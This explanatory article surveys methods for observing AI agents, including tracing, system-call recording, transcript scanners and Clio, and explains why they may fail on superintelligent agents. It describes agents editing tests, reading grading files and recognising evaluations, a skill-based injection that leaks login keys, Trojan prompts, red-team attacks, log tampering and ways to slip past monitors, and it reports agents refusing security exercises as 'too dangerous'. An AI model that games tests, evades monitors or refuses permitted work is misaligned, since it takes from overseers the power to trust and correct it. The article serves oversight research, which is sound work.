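# Tools for observing AI agents and why they may fail on superintelligent ones

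## What it means to observe an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, running code or sending messages. The people who run an agent observe it to learn what it is doing and whether that is what they asked for. They record its steps, lay the record out in readable form, run programs over it that flag bad behaviour, read the agent's written reasoning, inspect the numbers inside its neural network, measure its performance and, after a failure, reconstruct what happened. These methods rely on properties of today's agents that a far more capable agent might lack, such as reasoning written in ordinary language.

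### An agent at work on a bug

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug that makes a billing program charge some customers twice in months with 31 days. The agent consists of a language model and ordinary software that runs the commands the model writes. The model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It writes a command to open a file, and the software runs the command and adds the file's contents to the model's input. The model then writes the next command, which might edit a line or run the program's tests. This loop repeats, perhaps for dozens of rounds, until the model writes that the bug is fixed.

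Many current models write some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they issue a command. Here it might include a remark that a loop counts the last day of the month twice. For each token it reads or writes, the model also performs a computation whose intermediate results, called activations, are long lists of numbers. The programmer normally sees the commands and their results, and she may see some or all of the chain of thought. She does not see the activations unless she has access to the model itself.

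### Observability in control engineering

Engineers who design autopilots and chemical plants have used a precise concept of observability since Rudolf Kalman introduced it in 1960. They describe a system by its state, the numbers that determine how it will behave next, and its output, the readings that sensors take from it. The engineers' association IEEE defines a system as observable if any two different starting states produce outputs that an outside observer can tell apart.

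An object moving along a line at constant velocity has a state consisting of its position p and velocity v. At each step, p increases by v. If the object starts at position 3 with velocity 2, a position sensor reads 3 and then 5. The first reading is the starting position and the difference between the two is the velocity, so two readings determine the whole state. A speedometer would read 2 at every step, whether the object started at position 3 or position 300.

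In matrix form, the state x = (p, v) changes by the rule x(t+1) = Ax(t), where A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Each reading is y(t) = Cx(t), where C describes the sensor. The first two readings are therefore Cx(0) and CAx(0), and the observability matrix has the rows C and CA. With the position sensor, C is (1, 0) and the matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the matrix has rank 2, which equals the number of unknowns, and the equations y(0) = p and y(1) = p + v have a single solution. With the speedometer, C is (0, 1) and both rows are (0, 1), so the rank is 1 and p appears in neither equation.

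If a state consists of n numbers, readings after the nth can't settle anything the first n left open, because every row after the nth is a combination of the first n. Stanford's lecture notes *Observability and state estimation* conclude that if a system is unobservable, no signal processing of any kind can deduce its state from inputs and outputs.

A different sensor helps, as does knowing where the object started. Yadav, in *Output feedback control, Observability and observer design*, analyzes the same object in continuous time and finds that even a sensor measuring the sum of position and velocity is enough. Velocity alone fails because the observer lacks the initial conditions. The designer chooses the sensor, and Hogg (2025) notes in *Advanced Control Systems* that every extra measurement costs something. Noise turns observability from a yes-or-no property into a matter of degree. In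 the Stanford notes, four noisy range sensors track a particle across a plane once a second, and the error in its estimated starting position and velocity shrinks as readings accumulate.

### Where the analogy with neural networks stops

A language model also has a state that changes step by step and an output that people can watch. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) examines how far the resemblance goes, taking the state to be the window of text that the model is processing. Each new token enters the window and pushes out the oldest. Once the model has written enough tokens to fill the window, the state consists entirely of output that an observer can read. An observer who also saw the prompt knows the state from the beginning. The text determines the activations too, because the same network computes the same numbers from the same input.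 A model that works only in visible text is therefore observable in this formal sense.

The result fails when the observer cannot see part of the text because, as with the speedometer, the observer does not know the starting point. Companies commonly put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's words. Liu and colleagues gave two small models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, 100 different hidden prompts of one token each and observed up to 100 tokens of output. The largest group of hidden prompts that produced identical text made up 35% of the total for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B. A user prompt optimised to tell the hidden prompts apart cut that group to about 1% for GPT-2, but the model was still not observable.

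They also built a small Trojan horse. When asked whether large language models are dangerous, LLaMA-2-7B gave the same opening sentence with a malicious hidden prompt as with a harmless one, but with the malicious prompt it then pointed the reader to a link. A user who had read only the opening sentence could not tell which prompt was in place, while the provider who wrote the prompt could, so what counts as observable depends on who is looking. Another theorem shows that some models that feed vectors of numbers back to themselves instead of words are unobservable whatever the user does. Such designs would allow latent reasoning, which happens in internal numbers and is never written as text. Experts disagree about whether they will replace today's designs.

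The rank test itself does not carry over to language models. It requires linear equations, and its extension to other systems requires smooth ones. Liu and colleagues note that language models do not meet the smoothness conditions, and for systems with discrete states the check becomes a search through combinations. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes a few exceptions, which are variants of Mamba, an architecture that updates its state with matrices. The designers of these variants put the matrices into a form that makes observability explicit.

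A bigger difference is that the engineer picked position and velocity and understands what they mean. A developer can record every activation in a network, which is more than any sensor on an aircraft delivers, and still not know what the numbers represent. The developer also has no known true state to check an estimate against. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026), which tests state estimators on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, could measure an estimator's error only on a toy process whose hidden state can be computed exactly. Even there, success at reconstructing the true state did not guarantee success at steering the network.

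Unlike a moving object tracked by a sensor, some language models recognise when they are being tested (called evaluation awareness) and may act differently as a result.

For AI systems, researchers use a looser term, monitorability, which is how far one can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is doing as intended. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, applies the term to anything that makes a system easier or harder to monitor, and gives the chain of thought as an example of something that may make it easier. There is no matrix test for monitorability, so researchers have to estimate it by experiment.

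### Recording, visualising, monitoring and analysing

"Observing" an agent covers several different jobs, and the billing bug shows how they differ. Suppose the agent fails to find the error and instead edits the test to accept the double charge as correct, so that all tests pass.

Recording means saving what happened. A trace is a structured, timed record of the agent's steps and how they nest; a transcript is the full text of the run, including reasoning, actions and tool outputs. If an agent passes a test by editing the test file and the software keeps only the final result, the run looks like a success, and no later study of that record can show otherwise. Visualising means laying out the record so that a person can understand it, for instance as a timeline that shows the edit between a failed test run and a passed one, though someone still has to look at the timeline to notice the edit.

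A monitor partly removes that need. It is a program, often itself a language model, that reads the record, scores it for bad behaviour and can raise an alarm before the change reaches a customer's bill. AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use such monitors, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations*. Analysing takes longer and covers broader questions, such as how often the agent tampers with tests across a thousand runs and whether harder bugs make tampering more likely.

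*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) divides human oversight of agents into post-hoc auditing, real-time monitoring and steering. Steering goes beyond observation because it changes what the agent does, but it depends on the other two. All three require someone with time to read the records of the agent's activity.

Reviewers already have little time to read the records of what agents do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand, and that a reviewer's approval is meaningless without comprehension. Disk space is easier to add than reading time, so an organisation can hold a complete record of its agents and have very little idea what they did. More monitors and better displays can ease that problem, but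 they can't reveal a step that the software never recorded.

### The four oversight surfaces

In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, published *Loss of Oversight*, a study of how people oversee AI systems and how that might change. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from leading AI developers, government, non-profits and academia, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis. They define oversight as the ability to detect undesired behaviours or properties, whether by auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use or investigating an incident.

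The accompanying post, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, names four oversight surfaces, meaning parts of an AI system that people can observe. In the case of the billing bug they would be:

- External actions: the files the agent edits, the commands it runs, the tests it starts.
- Chain of thought: the text it writes while working out what to do.
- Internal activations: the numbers its network computes along the way.
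- Inter-agent communication: if the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, the messages between them.

The study's abstract divides the field differently, into five sources of signal, including training that aims to make a system honest and the way a system stores its memories.

Some surfaces are more informative than others. Taylor, the study's first author, and his co-authors call watching actions alone a floor. It works when the harm is plain from the action itself, as when an agent rewrites a test to hide a failure. A fix that works but leaves a subtle security hole would be much harder to catch this way, because the edit looks like any other. Reading the chain of thought adds a good deal. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to it outperformed monitors that saw only actions, and that leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. *Chain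 of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose contributors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommends investing in chain-of-thought monitoring but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

Activations are the least mature of these sources. The simplest tool for reading them is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property from a model's activations. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) cites work in which probes detected high-stakes conversations with much less compute than language-model monitors, and argues that prompts and final outputs alone no longer capture enough of the risk. Taylor and his co-authors agree that simple probes are entering production use, but judge the more ambitious methods not yet ready for broad safety-critical work.

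The study's main finding has two parts, and quoting only one misrepresents it. The first is that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. In a post on the forum LessWrong, written in a personal capacity, Taylor rates current oversight "Not great, not terrible". He says people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do something bad, and researchers can usually find a hidden goal that other researchers have built into a model, provided the model can itself report on that goal. He makes an exception for flaws the model has no insight into, such as an isolated backdoor, a bad behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off.

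Techniques for observing AI agents depend on properties that nobody has guaranteed. Models happen to reason in text, have limited ability to game their tests and hold internal representations that people can partly interpret. Taylor and colleagues identify more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. They conclude that its foundations are likely to erode unless developers intervene, and that newer methods are too immature to compensate. UK AISI reports that leading models already increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. It also points out that developers do not routinely track many of the relevant properties, so some could be lost without anyone noticing.

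This finding is structured expert judgement and deserves the weight such judgement usually gets. People can check the first half against working systems, but the second half is a forecast, and the experts disagree on several of the pathways. "Likely" in the study means a probability of 55 to 75%, and a reader who puts less trust in forecasts about AI could reasonably lower that for any single pathway. The broader claim is harder to dismiss because it requires only some of the twenty-odd pathways to open.

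### Agents beyond human ability

A superintelligent agent is a hypothetical agent that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. None exists, so nobody can test a monitor or a probe on one. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor and his co-authors limit their ratings to the period before AI systems fully automate AI research, and expressly exclude substantially superhuman systems.

Evidence on whether the tools would transfer has to come from elsewhere, such as trends across successive models. *Monitoring Monitorability* compared models of different sizes and with different amounts of computation at the time of use, and found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, which is mildly encouraging. But models are also getting better at recognizing tests, which is evidence against transfer. Either trend could end if developers change how they build models.

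Programs that play chess or Go far better than any human are a second source of evidence. Researchers can examine their internals and study how much of their play human experts can follow. One clear weakness of the comparison is that nothing in chess rewards a program for hiding its plans from its developers.

The third source is theory, which includes mathematical limits on what any observer can establish about an arbitrary program and less formal arguments about a weaker mind checking the work of a stronger one. An impossibility proof shows that no method works for every program in a class, but the agent that someone actually builds may be one of the easier ones to check, particularly if its developers try to make it so.

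## Recording what an agent does

Most software for running agents builds a trace out of spans. A span records one operation, such as a single call to the model or a single use of a tool, with its start time, its duration and whether it succeeded. Each span has an identifier, and every span except the one for the whole job also carries the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. A program can follow these links to rebuild the run as a tree, with the job at the root and individual calls at the leaves.

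### A trace of the billing bug

In this invented trace, the agent fixing the billing program (bug-fixer) hands the first test run to a second agent (tester). Names in the trace give an operation, then the agent, model or tool involved, following a pattern in the documentation of Honeycomb, a company that sells observability software.

| Span | Name | Parent | Start (s) | Duration (s) | Tokens in / out | Status |
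|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | invoke_agent bug-fixer | none | 0.0 | 52.0 | | ok |
| 2 | chat model-x | 1 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 1,850 / 120 | ok |
| 3 | execute_tool read_file | 1 | 3.2 | 0.1 | | ok |
| 4 | chat model-x | 1 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 4,310 / 460 | ok |
| 5 | invoke_agent tester | 1 | 9.7 | 34.5 | | ok |
| 6 | chat model-x | 5 | 9.7 | 1.5 | 900 / 60 | ok |
| 7 | execute_tool run_tests | 5 | 11.2 | 30.0 | | error: timeout |
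| 8 | chat model-x | 5 | 41.2 | 3.0 | 1,020 / 85 | ok |
| 9 | chat model-x | 1 | 44.2 | 4.1 | 4,900 / 210 | ok |
| 10 | execute_tool edit_file | 1 | 48.3 | 0.1 | | ok |
| 11 | execute_tool run_tests | 1 | 48.4 | 2.6 | | ok |
| 12 | chat model-x | 1 | 51.0 | 1.0 | 5,150 / 40 | ok |

The programmer can see at once that one failed test run took more than half of the 52 seconds. She can also add up the tokens for the six model calls, which used 18,130 input tokens and 975 output tokens in total. Each agent's input grows from one call to the next because the software resends that agent's earlier conversation to the model each time.

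She can't tell from this trace whether the agent fixed the bug. The tests hit a 30-second limit the first time and passed in 2.6 seconds after the edit. The agent may have repaired a slow loop or deleted the test that exercised the loop. Span 10 would look the same in both cases because it does not include the name of the edited file.

### What OpenTelemetry standardises

Different companies' tools can exchange traces only if they label spans the same way. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many software companies already use to record how their systems run, has been extending its standards to AI. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define a list of operation names, including the three in the trace above, and a set of labelled fields. Every span must include its operation and the model's provider, as well as the type of error if it failed. The agent's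 name and a conversation identifier are required when available, and token counts are only recommended.

Messages to and from the model, the system prompt and the tool descriptions are all "opt-in", so software following the conventions leaves them out until someone switches them on. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data. These messages include the arguments of tool calls, such as which file to edit. An organisation can therefore comply fully with the standard and record only a skeleton like the one above.

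The standard is also young. *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (Moshkovich and Zeltyn, 2025) found no widely adopted conventions for tracing agents. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including renaming the field that identifies the provider. According to the software company TrueFoundry, the project has since moved the AI conventions to a separate repository, where they are still labeled "Development". TrueFoundry adds that two teams can both produce valid OpenTelemetry records and still disagree about what a model call means.

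### What current tools capture

*Agent System Operations*, a survey by Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), compares 17 tools for observing agents. Most collect metrics (running totals such as cost and delay), logs and traces, as engineers do for ordinary web services. The tools add features for agents, such as managing test data and comparing prompts.

The survey gives two examples of failures that this data can miss. In the first, a patient asks a scheduling agent to move an appointment but keep the old slot until a new one is confirmed. The agent cancels the old slot first and then finds no free one. Every tool call returns a success code, so software that looks for errors finds none. In the second, an agent for expense claims classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and pays for it, and again every span completes normally. The first mistake is in the order of the calls and the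 second is in the meaning of a decision, and status fields don't record either of these.

Wang and colleagues also want tools to save the model's internal numbers and regular checkpoints. An organisation can collect the internal numbers if it runs an open model on its own machines. Checkpoints are copies of the agent's memory and environment, which an operator can use to restart a run from a point before things went wrong.

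A small experiment in the survey shows a limit of checkpoints. The researchers built 32 tasks, such as processing a refund, ran each three times and deliberately corrupted 72 of the 96 runs. When software attempted repairs only after a run had failed, the final result was correct in 99% of cases, but half of the runs had already performed an unsafe operation. For example, an agent could change the wrong customer's order before the software restored it. When software read the record during the run and interrupted the agent, the share of safe runs rose to 87.5%. The researchers planted these faults in small artificial workflows, so the percentages are weak evidence about real deployments, but repairs made after a run would also come too late to prevent unsafe operations there.

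### The agent's own record and an independent one

The records described so far come from the software around the model, which logs each command it passes on and each result it gets back. The alternative is to record at the level of the operating system. A program can't open a file, start another program or connect to another computer without making a request to the operating system, known as a system call. A recorder at this level captures the system calls of every program that the agent starts.

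The difference matters most when an agent runs a script. The software around the model treats a script as one command that prints some text and ends. While it runs, the script can read a hundred files, contact a server and start other programs, but the transcript will contain only the command and whatever the script printed.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an attack through a skill, which is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. An attacker has added a line to a citation-checking skill that tells the agent to refresh a cache by running a script. The script uploads the user's private login keys to an outside server, then runs the citation check the agent expected. The transcript shows only a single tool call that ended without error, but the system calls show a program opening the key file and connecting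 to the server. The agent in this example doesn't know what the script did, but an agent that wanted to hide something could write such a script itself.

AgentSpy, presented in October 2026, runs an agent inside a small virtual machine and records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every process it starts. It summarizes each run by listing the commands executed, the files opened and the hosts contacted, with a count for each. It doesn't use a language model to do this, so the same log always produces the same summary.

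To compare two runs, AgentSpy turns the counts into shares. If run a made 10 of its 12 connections to one database and 2 to another, the shares are 5/6 and 1/6. The similarity of runs a and b for one type of resource is the sum of the smaller shares divided by the sum of the larger ones:

sim(a, b) = Σ min(pₐ, p_b) / Σ max(pₐ, p_b)

If run b used only the first database, the smaller shares add up to 5/6 and the larger ones to 7/6, and dividing the first sum by the second gives 5/7, or about 0.71. AgentSpy averages this score over commands, files and hosts. A low score shows a developer which run to look at. In one task, the agent had to find fabricated citations, and all three runs passed the tests. Two runs resembled each other, but the third run's commands had a similarity of only 0.36 to those of either, because its agent searched Bing and DuckDuckGo after the usual database gave no clear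 match.

The team ran 77 tasks three times each with three recent models. In 92.2% of comparisons, sets of runs of the same task were more alike than sets that included another task. Two of the researchers then inspected by hand the summaries for the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed every test. In 18% of these combinations, they found activity unrelated to the task in at least one run, and in 17% the agent had reached its answer without using some or all of the guidance supplied. In six combinations, all with the model deepseek-v4-flash, the agent had read the files used to grade it.

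The 18% includes the DuckDuckGo search, which many people would call a reasonable attempt at the job, so it is not a rate of misconduct. The study also compared its findings with tests of the final result, not with transcripts. A careful reader of the transcripts might have found some of the same behaviour, so the study does not measure how often transcripts leave something out. It does show that passing tests are weak evidence about how an agent worked.

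A second experiment used tampered skills from five categories of attack. The agent worked through each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it, for a total of 50 runs. It carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs that contained the instruction. AgentSpy's rules flagged 14 of those 18 runs and none of the other 32. All four misses were backdoors, in which the script added a hostile address to the project's settings as a place to send code. The agent never sent anything there. The recorder could have captured the settings change, but no rule flagged it, because the rules allow changes inside the agent's own working folder.

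Recording system calls appears to add little overhead. Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown in any of 12 comparisons, although with ten runs per condition they could have detected only a large one. A bigger drawback is that system calls don't show why an agent acted. AgentSpy logs that a program opened a file but omits most later operations on the open file to keep the log manageable. When the researchers couldn't tell what an agent was trying to do, they went back to the transcript. The two records work best together, and any disagreement between them is worth investigating.

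### Records in several hands

An independent recorder still covers only the machine it runs on, while agents increasingly act through other companies' services. Suppose the programmer's employer built the billing agent on a model rented from an AI company, and the agent finishes by uploading its fix to a code-hosting site. The AI company, as model provider, receives the text of every model call but cannot see the commands run. The employer, as deployer, operates the agent and can in principle see everything that goes in and out of it. The hosting site, as tool provider, sees the upload but not the instructions that led to it.

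*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes activity logs that record selected inputs and outputs of an agent, in more detail where the risk is higher. Deployers and tool providers would both keep logs, because the deployer's may better show how a tool affects the agent's overall behaviour, while the tool provider's may better show the effects of the tool itself. Some harms appear only long after the agent has acted, so they may have to keep the logs even after the agent has stopped running.

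Agent identifiers would connect the logs. An identifier is a mark on an agent's output that shows the recipient that an agent is involved and possibly which one. It could be a line in the header of a request to an online service. In a blog post with the same title, Chan describes a deployer that sends a bank a unique ID along with an agent's payment. The identifier can come with an agent card, which might list the agent's underlying model, the tools it may use, its goals and the people responsible for it. If a bank's customers report a scam, a regulator could match the ID on the payments to a card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

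Two years later, the pieces exist only in part. In *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, Dey and Viradecha (2026) cite Microsoft's Entra Agent ID as a sign that companies are investing in agent identity, but they consider it unresolved whether an agent created on one platform can prove who it is on another. They also audited Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents, and found that it keeps logs only for a rolling window and offers no way to search them.

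Some gaps in the record are deliberate. Chan and colleagues report that cloud companies offer business customers language models without logging. They accept that there are good reasons for this, since a full record of what someone's agent does is nearly a full record of that person's affairs. Users can also run an agent on their own hardware, where no deployer keeps a log. A bank could refuse agents that lack an identifier, but an agent might then use the bank's website as a human customer would.

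### What every record assumes

Anyone who relies on a record assumes that it is complete, that the agent cannot alter it and that the logged events are the ones that matter.

How complete a record is depends mostly on money, privacy and will. Moshkovich and Zeltyn recommend saving only a sample of traces when the volume becomes too large, which works for finding slow servers but could miss a rare act of sabotage. Organisations can choose to keep every trace, and some may have to because of legal duties to keep logs, which a later section covers. Complete records are somewhat harder to keep for more capable agents, which can do more per step through code they have written, use more outside services and start agents of their own. Chan and colleagues note that there is no established method for detecting when an agent has created another.

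Engineers already know how to protect logs from tampering. Many agents run with the same permissions as their user, so an agent may be able to edit a log that its own software writes to the same disk. The solution is to send each entry straight to a separate machine where entries can be added but not changed. AgentSpy offers only partial protection. Its design assumes that the host's operating system and the agent's software are benign, and it gathers the evidence inside the agent's virtual machine before copying it out. An agent that took control of that virtual machine could in principle change the log first. This is a practical concern because falsified records featured in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which a later section reconstructs.

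A superintelligent agent would presumably be better than any human at finding flaws in the software that confines it, so it might be able to tamper with even a protected log. But a log server can record the agent's actions without interpreting them, and engineers can make it small and simple enough to check thoroughly. If an agent is far more capable than humans, a protected log is therefore more likely to remain reliable than methods that require someone to follow the agent's thinking.

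The weakest assumption is that the logged events are the ones that matter, and better storage won't fix this. Somebody has to decide in advance what to record and what to count as suspicious, and the missed backdoors showed that these choices can fail even against an unsophisticated attack. Recording more than anyone currently needs helps, because investigators can return to old logs with new questions. But no amount of recording exposes a security hole that reviewers cannot recognise, and a more capable agent could write subtler ones.

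## Summarising and visualising the record

A company that runs a thousand agents, each writing 50 tokens a second, produces 50,000 tokens a second. An English word averages about one and a third tokens, so this is about 37,500 words a second. If each person reads 250 words a minute, the company would need about 9,000 people reading without pause to keep up, or about 27,000 working in eight-hour shifts.

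A single run can also produce a transcript of hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to the overview *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent*, and 200,000 tokens would take one person ten hours to read. Organisations therefore have to compress the record before anyone looks at it. They can draw it as a timeline or a graph, reduce it to statistics, or have a language model read it and report back. Each method discards part of the record, so viewers will miss any misbehaviour that shows only in that part.

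### Timelines and trace trees

A timeline shows each span as a bar. The bar starts at the operation's start time, and its length shows the duration. A trace tree lists the same spans, with each indented under its parent.

Showing each operation as a bar scaled by time helps an engineer find a slow server, but an operation's duration has little to do with how much harm it can do. If the 52-second trace of the billing bug filled a screen 1,000 pixels wide, the bar for the failed test run would be 577 pixels wide. The file edit, which may have deleted the test, took 0.1 seconds, so its bar would be 2 pixels wide.

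Trees show structure well. Wang and colleagues describe agents that hand their work to a sub-agent, which hands it to another, until the software reaches its depth limit. In a tree this looks like a branch that keeps getting deeper, which a person can spot in seconds without reading the transcript. Wang and colleagues also describe plans that leave out a necessary subtask. A tree contains only operations that took place, so it doesn't show the omission. A reviewer may notice that the tree has no span for a security check, for example, but only if they already know the agent should have run one.

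### Graphs of agents, tools and memories

If an agent uses one tool forty times, a tree has forty separate entries for it. *Mind the Gap* (Wicaksono, Wu et al., 2025) presents AgentSeer, a program that turns a trace into two linked graphs. In the action graph, each node is one call to the model, and arrows show where the information went next. In the component graph, the nodes are the agents, tools and memories involved. AgentSeer builds both graphs automatically, using fixed rules that match spans to node types.

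The team tried it on an assistant that analyses an online shop's sales. The assistant had six agents: one that talked to the user, a manager and four specialists. Four user requests produced 29 actions, and the researchers used the graph as a list of places to attack. They took 15 harmful prompts that already worked against the underlying model, GPT-OSS-20B, on its own, and inserted them at each of the 29 actions. The success rate ranged from 13% (2 of the 15 prompts) at one action to 87% (13 of 15) at another.

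They then took 15 harmful goals that had failed against the model alone and refined new attacks at each action, some of which succeeded. On average, attacks succeeded in 46% of cases at actions that ended in a tool call, compared with 37% at other actions. Input length, which ranged from 2,000 to 5,500 tokens, had no clear effect.

A developer who tested only the model would have missed these differences. The graph divided the run into places to test, and the attacks showed which were weak. As Wicaksono and colleagues point out, AgentSeer does not detect attacks itself. Their evidence comes from one assistant and one fairly small model. When they reused successful prompts from the second experiment at the same action, the prompts were 50 to 80% less effective, so the exact ranking of the 29 actions might well change if the experiment were repeated.

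A graph with 29 actions fits on a screen. If each of a thousand agents calls its model once every ten seconds, the graph gains 360,000 nodes an hour. Somebody then has to decide which nodes to merge or hide, and that decision determines what a viewer can find.

### Statistics of behaviour

A statistic takes up no more room for a million actions than for ten. Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, proposes describing agents by their entropy, a quantity from information theory that measures how evenly a set of choices is spread. If an agent makes a share pᵢ of its tool calls to tool i, its tool entropy in bits is

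H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If an agent divides its calls equally among four tools, each tool's share is 0.25. Since log₂ 0.25 is −2, each tool contributes 0.5 bits to the entropy, for a total of 2 bits, the maximum for four tools. If the agent instead makes 97% of its calls to one tool and 1% to each of the other three, the main tool contributes 0.043 bits and the others 0.066 bits each, for a total of about 0.24 bits. An agent that uses only one tool has an entropy of zero.

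Arigbabu applies the same formula to types of action, outcomes and trajectories, which are the complete sequences of steps an agent follows. Measuring trajectory entropy requires repeated runs, and the result is zero if the agent takes the same steps every time. Moderate trajectory entropy with low outcome entropy can be a good sign, because the agent varies its method and still reaches the same result. Arigbabu also defines information gain as the fall in the entropy of an agent's beliefs as it gathers evidence, but many agents do not report their beliefs as probabilities.

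These measures help operators notice change. If an agent has always relied on one search tool and its tool entropy suddenly jumps, an operator has a reason to open the traces. The measures don't track quality, and Arigbabu doesn't claim they do. In a trial with 72 artificial runs, the agent design with the highest trajectory entropy, 1.89 bits, succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 78% for a design with 1.80 bits and 39% for one with zero.

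The formula uses only the sizes of the shares, not which tool each share belongs to. An agent that makes 97% of its calls to read files and 1% each to edit, test and delete them has a tool entropy of 0.24 bits, and so does an agent that makes 97% of its calls to delete files and 1% each to read, edit and test them. Tool and action entropy also don't depend on the order of the agent's steps. The scheduling agent described earlier, which cancelled an appointment before it had found a new one, could have the same action entropy as a careful agent that found the new one first. Trajectory entropy doesn't help if the agent makes the same mistake every time, because its value is then zero.

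Identical values can also come from the way the record was set up. Arigbabu built a study-planning agent twice, once with an OpenAI model and once with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, using different software frameworks. Both versions had an action entropy of 2.322 bits, a tool entropy of 2 bits and a trajectory entropy of zero. The action entropies matched because the shared trace format divided every run into the same five steps, and log₂ 5 is about 2.322. Arigbabu notes that the match is not evidence that the two systems behave identically.

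An agent trying to avoid attention could use its tools in the usual proportions, which would take much less skill than fooling someone who reads its commands.

### Language models as readers

Timelines and entropy do not use the words in a transcript. Organisations use other language models to read the words at this scale. UK AISI worked with Meridian Labs to build Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that can process thousands of transcripts in parallel. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes the tool's scanners, which are functions that take part of a transcript and return a short result. Some scanners search for fixed phrases, while others ask a language model a question about the text.

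*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build a scanner. The analyst defines a question, gathers the transcripts into a database, reads some of them, refines the question, writes the scanner, checks it against human labels and uses the results.

In their worked example, agents attempted 40 computer-security exercises ten times each and scored lower than expected. The team read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found agents that declined steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many different words. The team therefore asked a language model to put each transcript into one of four categories:

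- No refusal: the agent makes an honest attempt.
- Partial refusal: the agent objects but still makes real progress.
- Indirect refusal: the agent avoids the task without openly refusing.
- Critical refusal: the agent keeps refusing and never attempts the task.

The scanner reads the whole transcript because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In early trials, the scanner sometimes continued the security exercise instead of grading it, so the team had to clarify the scanner's instructions.

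On 400 transcripts that a researcher had labelled, the scanner chose the right category 99.0% of the time. (The guide names both GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 as the model used for scanning.) On the simpler question of whether the agent had refused at all, its F1 score was 0.998 out of a maximum of 1. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P (precision) is the share of flagged transcripts that contain a refusal and R (recall) is the share of refusals that the scanner flags.

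The result is impressive, but refusals are easy to identify. Dubois and colleagues considered them objective enough for a single researcher to label. They do not settle how much accuracy falls as transcripts get longer or how best to detect abstract behaviour such as evaluation awareness. Earlier research found that models tend to overlook material in the middle of long texts. Scanners also sometimes report content that is not in the transcript, so the guide recommends making them cite the relevant lines.

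Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, chains several readings together. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a typical search. A database query selects 100 transcripts, and a language model reads each one separately to answer a question, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and why. Another query gathers the 100 answers into a list, and one more call to the model sorts them by root cause. The user can then run another round of reading with the resulting groups as the only permitted answers. The sorting call receives only the answers, so it cannot recover anything the first reading left out.

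Such searches can explain a score. GPT-5.1 Codex, a coding model from OpenAI, scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Transluce's analysis, summarised on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, traced the drop to time-outs, which ended 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's. The overall score didn't show whether an agent got the answer wrong or ran out of time.

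*Introducing Analysis Plans* (Transluce, 2026) describes a search for cheating on SWE-rebench, a test built from recent software problems. At the developers' request, a coding agent wrote an analysis that sampled 200 successful runs and had GPT-5.5 read each one, and they found instances of cheating in about 15 minutes. They also warn that an AI analyst may misread data, make unjustified assumptions or cherry-pick examples that support a misleading story, and that the finished report won't show these problems. Transluce's tool, Docent, therefore shows every step for a person to approve and attaches citations to the claims of the model that reads the transcripts.

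### Clio and its measured accuracy

Scanners start from a question. Clio, a system that Anthropic built to study conversations between people and its Claude models, starts from the data and looks for patterns that nobody has asked about. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five stages:

1. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation, for instance of its topic, and leaves out private details.
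2. Another model converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then places k centre points among the embeddings, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats.
3. A language model reads samples from each group and writes a title and description.
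4. The system arranges the groups, which may number in the thousands, under broader headings.
5. An analyst explores the result as a tree or as a map on which similar groups lie close together.

The team estimated that a run over 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices. Those conversations total 100 million tokens, which would take one person about 5,000 hours to read. A thousand agents each writing 50 tokens a second would produce that many in 33 minutes.

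Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. In a separate check of 5,904 assignments to groups, an average of 3% of the conversations in each group did not clearly belong there. To test the whole process, the team generated almost 20,000 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% under the right topic, compared with the 5% expected from random guessing.

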